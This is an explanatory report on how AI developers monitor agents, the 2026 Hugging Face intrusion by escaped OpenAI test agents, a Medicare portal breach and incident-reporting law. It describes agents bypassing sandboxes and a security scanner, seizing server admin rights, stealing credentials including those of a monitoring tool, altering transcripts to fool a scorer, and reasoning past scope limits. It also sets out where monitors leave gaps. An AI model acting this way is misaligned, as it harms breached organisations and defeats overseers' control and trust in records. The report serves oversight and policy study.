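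The remaining dispute was over whether to publish monitoring figures, since a model that learns from them how closely its developer watches it might adapt its behaviour. Williams thought it more important to make monitoring an industry norm, because other companies seemed to be doing worse on resources, coverage and the capability of their monitors. The risk from publishing the coverage figure is probably small, because a capable model could assume that someone is watching. A description of the gaps in monitoring would be more useful to it. According to rud.is (2026), a commentator's website, Anthropic left specific weaknesses out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

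### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI paused access to the model after it misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed.

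In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then published its method. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

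In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated the task. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it bypassed the scanner and said so openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI uses the case to show that steps can each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would approve.

A control that checks one action at a time can miss such a sequence. The March monitor could read whole transcripts, but it sent cases to people after the actions had taken place. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the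 model to remember instructions better during long runs, created new tests from the incidents and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

Alerting the user helps because the user knows what the task was, but the user also wants it finished and may be too quick to resume it. A security team would have less of a stake in the result but would need longer to understand the work.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The low rating seems to reflect the lucky outcome more than the action. The replay also used incidents that OpenAI had already studied, so it is weak evidence of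 how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

OpenAI restored limited access to the model and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the company had paused the model but warned against patching each failure separately. He thought that learning from deployment works if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that repeated patching only postpones a larger failure. He considered better memory for instructions a partial answer because it addresses a cause that several incidents might share.

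### Reviewing a run or checking an action

Reviewing a run after it ends doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't prevent anything the agent has already done. Checking an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the result. A monitor can also run alongside the agent, which keeps working unless the monitor intervenes.

The table compares the three for the billing run, which had 90 tool calls and a 120,000-token transcript. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the transcript grows steadily, the monitor rereads all of it at each check, and each check takes five seconds.

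| When the monitor reads | Time the agent waits | Tokens the monitor reads | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the run | None | 120,000 | Harm after the run |
| Every ten minutes, alongside the agent | None, unless it pauses the run | 300,000 | Later steps in the run |
| Before every tool call | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 million | The action itself |

Servers can reuse some of the computation from earlier checks, so the last option takes less compute than its token count suggests. False alarms are harder to avoid. If a check wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless tool calls, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 9% of harmless runs of this length. If a person had to approve every call and took a minute each time, the forty-minute run would take more than two hours.

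Checking only actions that are hard to undo would delay the agent much less. If five of the 90 calls were hard to undo, the agent would wait 25 seconds in total. A check on publishing code outside the company could have stopped the contest entry, if the agent could not bypass it. But someone has to decide in advance which actions to check, and a harmful sequence may consist entirely of unchecked actions.

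When a monitor runs alongside an agent, the company has to decide how often it checks. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guidance for coding agents, describes Wink, a system that periodically inspects an agent's work without making the agent wait. Wink's interval is set in advance, so it doesn't check more often when the agent is in trouble. A company could shorten the interval after an agent tries and fails to cross a boundary, such as after the long-running model's first encounter with the scanner.

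Blocking actions also limits what OpenAI can learn about how models would behave without safeguards, as the company notes in its work on measuring alignment. If a check stops the billing agent from deleting a table, for instance, OpenAI learns that the agent tried to delete it, but not whether the agent would have noticed the mistake and restored the data.

Anthropic uses both blocking and monitoring, and assesses them separately. Its blocking measures include classifiers in internal deployments, and AI models also help review proposed code changes. OpenAI also lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring among its defences.

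### Internal monitoring in late 2026

The 99.9% figure applied only to coding traffic. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident began in July. In August the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, used part of that time to expand monitoring.

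OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a larger system with four automated layers. Activation probes screen much of the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer flags a run, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the monitored agent's full history and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is valuable because the monitored agent does not write the network logs.

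OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass, because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes caught 80% of harmful runs, the random sample would raise the share of harmful runs reaching the reviewer to only 81%.

Internal coding traffic does not go through the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the reviewer reads it at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For an agent that works all day, these checks matter more than a promise of human review within 30 minutes of the end.

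During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run was still under way, so the team could intervene, but 18 minutes is long enough for an agent to send a file or publish code.

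It is unclear how much computing power this monitoring uses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions a 20% increase in computing overhead during development, but that figure may include other safeguards.

In October, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined how OpenAI's employees used GPT-5.5 and any model of equal or greater power as agents. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This is lower than OpenAI's March figure but doesn't contradict it, because METR counted all agent traffic, not just coding. METR's estimate shows that near-total coverage of coding did not extend to everything OpenAI's agents did.

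Monitoring a high percentage of traffic can still leave an important gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the rules for sorting traffic may accidentally send high-risk activity to weaker monitors. It proposes that outside evaluators specifically check coverage of consequential work, such as activity involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or production systems. A company that left only 1% of its traffic unmonitored would still have a serious problem if that 1% included every agent with access to the weights.

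Anthropic monitors less of its traffic than OpenAI does and concentrates on the riskier parts. According to rud.is's reading of the August risk report, roughly half of its agents' tokens pass through a monitor that sees both prompts and responses. A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 runs a week to human reviewers. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, but these similar rates don't show which company's agents behave better, because the companies have different amounts of traffic and different thresholds, and neither figure includes the cases their monitors missed.

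Google DeepMind built a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent after studying one million tasks that coding agents had carried out, Axios reports.

GovAI knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring. It judged that what those two had published was not enough for outsiders to assess how well the monitoring works. It asks companies to disclose the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of realistic synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that the reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

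## The Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which warnings were recorded but not acted on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had extensive records of what the agents did, and some of its staff had noticed trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI failed at least once at each step needed for records to prevent harm: reading them, telling someone who could intervene, and intervening.

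Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26. Many of them embarrass OpenAI, which is a reason to believe them, but OpenAI says little in the report about why its staff decided as they did. Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research published a second account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

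### From the first sighting to disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. But all the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and during training runs in May, agents had begun leaving one another messages there. The first message, on May 12, asked for a missing file.

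| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did | Which step failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission | OpenAI describes no response | Passing on |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Acting |
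| July 5 | After the shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline and replaced it | Passing on |
| July 7 | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Acting |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | Reading |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later | Acting (slowly) |
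| July 20–21 | OpenAI's evidence matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | None |

*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. More precisely, one team knew. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The most likely explanation is that nobody passed the news on to them, but this is uncertain because OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. If the team did raise the matter and a manager dismissed it, the failure was in not acting on the warning.

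The June 27 alert is the clearest case of a failure to act. The tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the shared server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI gives no reason, but staff expect signs of hacking during a hacking test, so they may have considered the alert explained once it was traced to the test. The responders' finding should have prevented that conclusion, because the agents were supposed to work alone and were instead sending each other messages.

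Agents had gained administrator rights over the shared server the day before, and they kept them for more than a week. OpenAI discovered this only because the agents' heavy use crashed the server late on July 4. Within two days, staff had taken the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and informed the software's maker. But they treated the problem as a fault in the software, when it was also a fault in the agents, which had learned to look for such flaws and share them. The June responders had identified the message board, but that finding had not reached the leaders who needed it when the tests resumed on July 7.

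By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet. That afternoon they set up a new message board, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials, some internal data and private code. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

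The answer to Hugging Face's question was in OpenAI's transcripts, but OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover these tests. Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation run on a separate system that OpenAI does not monitor by default. OpenAI therefore monitored its coding agents closely but not a test that paired highly capable models with reduced safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded in July that "OpenAI just didn't look." That is fair for the days of the intrusion, but the technical report later revealed that people did look in May and June, and the tests continued.

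The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies that tool as the one that had raised the alarm.

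Nobody connected the two attacks until July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. Neither company could have been nearly as sure of the connection from its own records alone.

Even then OpenAI did not have a full list of what was running. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 the company found one more version in light use. Responders can't stop an agent they don't know about, and a list of every running copy of a model takes up almost no space.

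All the automated alerts in this history came from ordinary monitoring of networks, accounts and servers, not from a program that read what the agents wrote. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, this monitoring gave OpenAI enough information to stop the test.

### Would current monitoring have caught it?

In its report, OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." The report gives no test results with this claim. OpenAI does say that it searched millions of past runs after the incident, and that hindsight had made it better at finding this kind of behaviour.

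In October the company said it had replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors in place. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today. These figures depend on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's timeline puts agents on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers 76 hours later, at 04:38 on July 11. The shorter interval in the replay suggests that it was counted from a later event, perhaps one of the sandbox escapes on July 9.

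The claim is believable with respect to detection, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. There were also many chances to catch them. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 were on the board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each of those 50, and its errors were independent, it would have had a 99.5% chance of catching at least one.

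Even random sampling might have caught the problem. An overseer who read 1% of the runs would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the first 50 participants, and a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one of the eventual 1,200. Sampling easily finds faults this common, and OpenAI missed this one because nobody was reading these transcripts.

The claim is OpenAI's own judgement, made in hindsight, and there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. OpenAI built the monitors after it had studied the incident, so the replay can't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. The claim also comes without a false alarm rate. Harmless runs of a hacking test include many actions that look like an attack, and a monitor that paged the security team about all of them would also have passed the replay. The independent investigators could not check the claim, because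 OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside the agreed scope of their work and they did not see the company's report before its publication.

A page to the security team also doesn't stop an agent. The alert of June 27 gave far more than a day's warning, but the test continued. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alarms may therefore matter more than the new monitors. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default in June, when the test went on unless someone found a reason to stop it.

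OpenAI aims to check some of its traffic at least every 30 minutes. At that rate, about an hour and a half could pass between an agent's action and a pause. That delay would have been short enough to limit this attack, because more than eleven hours passed between the first leak from Hugging Face's servers and the first command that agents ran on them. It would be too long for an agent that can do its damage in one step.

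OpenAI already offers customers a safeguard in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before the agent can carry them out. OpenAI also says that, in preliminary experiments, this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Such a check could have blocked the actions without anyone having to answer a page, but OpenAI did not use it in the July tests.

### How far the new monitoring has got

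In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in all work where a model has access to tools, not just in internal coding. By October 29, the monitoring system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its frontier models, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. This coverage includes tests like those in July, which had not been monitored. OpenAI had not yet reached its wider goal, since METR estimated that month that some of the employees' agent traffic was not yet eligible for monitoring.

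According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company has also split the investigation of flagged runs between separate AI investigators for security and for alignment. The security investigators look for events that may need immediate intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. This could help avoid a repeat of June's mistake, when responders seem to have checked whether the activity had a known source but not whether the agents were still doing their task.

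In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged did not respond. RBC-Ukraine reports in *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* (2026) that the October system can automatically halt affected work in critical cases until someone has investigated. OpenAI also planned more of the ordinary telemetry that had raised the alarms in June and July: a common minimum of account and network monitoring across its research systems, sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated tests of the controls.

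### Reading the records afterwards

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research tested how much outsiders can learn from records after an incident. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

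Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, a person reading at 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and about a hundred years of full-time work to read them all. AI models could process the whole set in ten minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed that OpenAI allowed the investigators.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and other agents followed up the results. Reading the agents' output then became the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

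The investigators call their analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out. Critics of OpenAI's earlier monitor had worried about this arrangement, in which a model judges related models.

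Still, the investigators believe they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Their findings are most reliable where they could check one record against another, as they did to find out how much was missing.

### What the first set of transcripts left out

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the run that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, and estimated from a larger check that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

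For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from any ExploitGym run in the period that had touched the main message board. When the investigators repeated their check on this larger set, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in that set, and 93 to the exact action. The method needs only two records of the same events, made in different places. An outside evaluator could use it to check whether a company has handed over everything relevant.

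The larger set changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully altered parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI's first selection used a reasonable criterion, and there is no sign the company meant to hide anything, but a report based on that selection would have missed one of the most important facts about the incident.

The larger set was also incomplete. The investigators estimate that it captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had gaps where an agent's computing environment had reset. The set contained almost nothing from before July 6. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised server's storage, but it also told the investigators that the move to a new server had erased the old message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the move. As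 a result, outsiders know least about the weeks when OpenAI had its best chances to intervene.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions and gave only an approximate start and end for each run. The investigators had to estimate the other times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and OpenAI looked up 20 exact times so that they could test this method. An ordinary trace would have recorded the time of every action for about a kilobyte per step, a small addition to the text that OpenAI had already kept.

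Records can also support more than one account of why something happened. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions online. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. An overseer who accepted OpenAI's account might just protect the answers better, which would do little to discourage agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

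One of the twelve searches looked for agents that tried to warn a person about what was going on. It found none, though between three and six considered it. Some regarded it as outside their task, and others saw no way to report anything. An oversight system that relied on agents to report each other would have received no warning from these runs. But the agents had no obvious channel for such a report, so it's unclear from the incident whether they would have used one.

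### Records that an agent can alter

Agents had altered tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. As far as their reasoning showed, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not human readers. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive changes and found none, and they found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript, but they could not rule out either.

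OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts the company observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Until it does, a company planning its own monitoring should assume that a model may be able to alter the logs its monitors read.

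The seven percent figure understates the problem. A monitor's recall on honest transcripts is weak evidence of its recall on altered ones, and overseers most need to see the runs that an agent has reason to alter. Knowing that some results are false also makes every other result in the set a little less certain.

The remedy is to keep the records on a system that the agent cannot write to. Suppose the billing agent's transcript contains the line "all tests passed". If that line comes only from the agent's own machine, an agent that has taken over the machine may have put it there. If a separate system also logs which programs ran, the overseer can check the transcript against that log. If the log showed no test run, the overseer would know the line was false, and the mismatch would be a stronger warning than anything in the transcript. The fourth layer of OpenAI's newer system makes this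 kind of comparison.

The separate system also needs its own credentials. On July 19, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool along with hundreds of other secrets, so any logs in that tool might not have stayed safe from them for long. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack control systems, and to use several independent controls.

Finally, records have to be copied off the monitored system as events happen. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator rights on its server. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages by then, but they can't be sure. If the server had sent each message to a separate store as it arrived, later changes on the server would not have affected the copy. The messages from before July 6 would also have survived, and staff could have replaced the compromised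 server without erasing evidence that investigators needed three weeks later.

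## What governments and outside evaluators are told

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident worked from transcripts that OpenAI selected for them, and most governments see far less. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of its records for signs of misbehaving agents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Fifty petabytes could hold the transcripts of 100 billion runs as long as the billing run. When OpenAI's review found a break-in at an Australian government website, the government first learned of the break-in from an email.

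Companies could tell outsiders more by sending fuller and more frequent reports, or by letting them examine the telemetry themselves. Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on reports.

### Logs and deadlines in the law

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed telemetry rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which must also monitor how it operates. Authorities can request the logs but do not receive them routinely.

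Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Companies do not have to follow the high-risk rules yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, an agent that repairs billing software would not normally count as high-risk.

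As The Next Web explains, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

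California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but does not take effect until 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar transparency measure.

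| Rule | What a company must do | Who receives it | Time limit | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Keep automatic logs of high-risk systems | Authorities, on request | Keep for at least 6 months | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Not until the high-risk rules apply |
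| AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The same, for companies that signed | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but voluntary |
| SB 53, incidents | Report critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
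| SB 53, imminent danger to life | Warn of a risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Yes |
| SB 53, internal use | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from January 1, 2027 |

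All of the incident deadlines start when someone becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors little of its traffic will have less to report. The reports can also be brief. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use. None of the rules requires a company to send transcripts routinely.

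Some incidents fall outside the definitions. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a company has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 does cover internal models, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

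On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, broader laws, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The Attorney General says the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit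 singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

### The Medicare breach, interval by interval

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays, which matter more than the harm, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

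| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
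| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, so no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. A duty to keep logs would not have helped either, because OpenAI already had the records and found the breach only when it searched through billions of test and training runs. Monitoring during the test could have caught the breach in June, but no law in the table sets a time limit for checking the records of internal tests.

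The Australian government agency had its own telemetry and could later check its logs against OpenAI's account, but its systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

A reporting deadline could have shortened the next interval, the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, more than any other. Counting from August 12, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on August 15, the EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on August 17, and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. OpenAI would have had to report two to nearly four weeks earlier.

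But the breach might not have met the conditions for reporting. Nobody was killed or injured, so it would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, and a break-in that the Australian government rated as low impact might not count as "serious" under the EU code. The reports would also have gone to Sacramento, Brussels or New York, and none of the deadlines covers telling the organisation that the agent attacked, which is best placed to fix the vulnerability. Warning Services Australia on August 17 would have required either a duty to notify the victim or an official abroad who passed the report on.

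OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report could have sent the agency looking for an intrusion that never happened, but the agency could have begun its own checks while OpenAI continued. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is better to inform others "even with partial information". Article 73 allows this kind of incomplete first report.

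The last delay was on the government's side. OpenAI had emailed the agency's inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff then needed four days to confirm the flaw. The news took nine days in all to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A reporting law could shorten this by naming one recipient, with staff on duty and instructions on whom to tell next. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

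Once news of the breach had spread within the government, officials also had reasons to control it. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. The Prime Minister announced the breach on September 24, but a report to a government may take much longer to reach the public or other agencies with the same flaw.

### Checking the reports that companies write

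Incident reports cover only events that a company has noticed and considers serious. Periodic risk reports can be broader. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the dangers of its models and how it manages them, and METR reviews parts of these reports with access to nonpublic evidence. For its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

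An outside review can change how readers judge a report. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the risks of models that automate AI research, relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Readers with only Anthropic's report would have struggled to judge this. The review showed that Anthropic had not established that the risk was low, though it did not prove that the risk was high.

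Outsiders can also write the report themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Comparing several companies can reveal a fault that they share. But the assessment window lasted only four weeks and closed two months before OpenAI's agents posted their first message on the shared server. Even a good report is soon out of date because companies are constantly training new models.

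The Next Web reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish traces that show what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Many more people could then look for faults. But a trace detailed enough for an investigator can also expose private data or unfixed security flaws. A company could remove such details and publish the rest of the traces from a few serious incidents, though the public would again have to trust its choice of what to remove.

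Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that reports are no longer enough. His company backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 he was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models.

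### What METR wants after an incident

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR recommended that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It said independent researchers should lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

METR wants an investigation to establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together. It also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour by rewarding it, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

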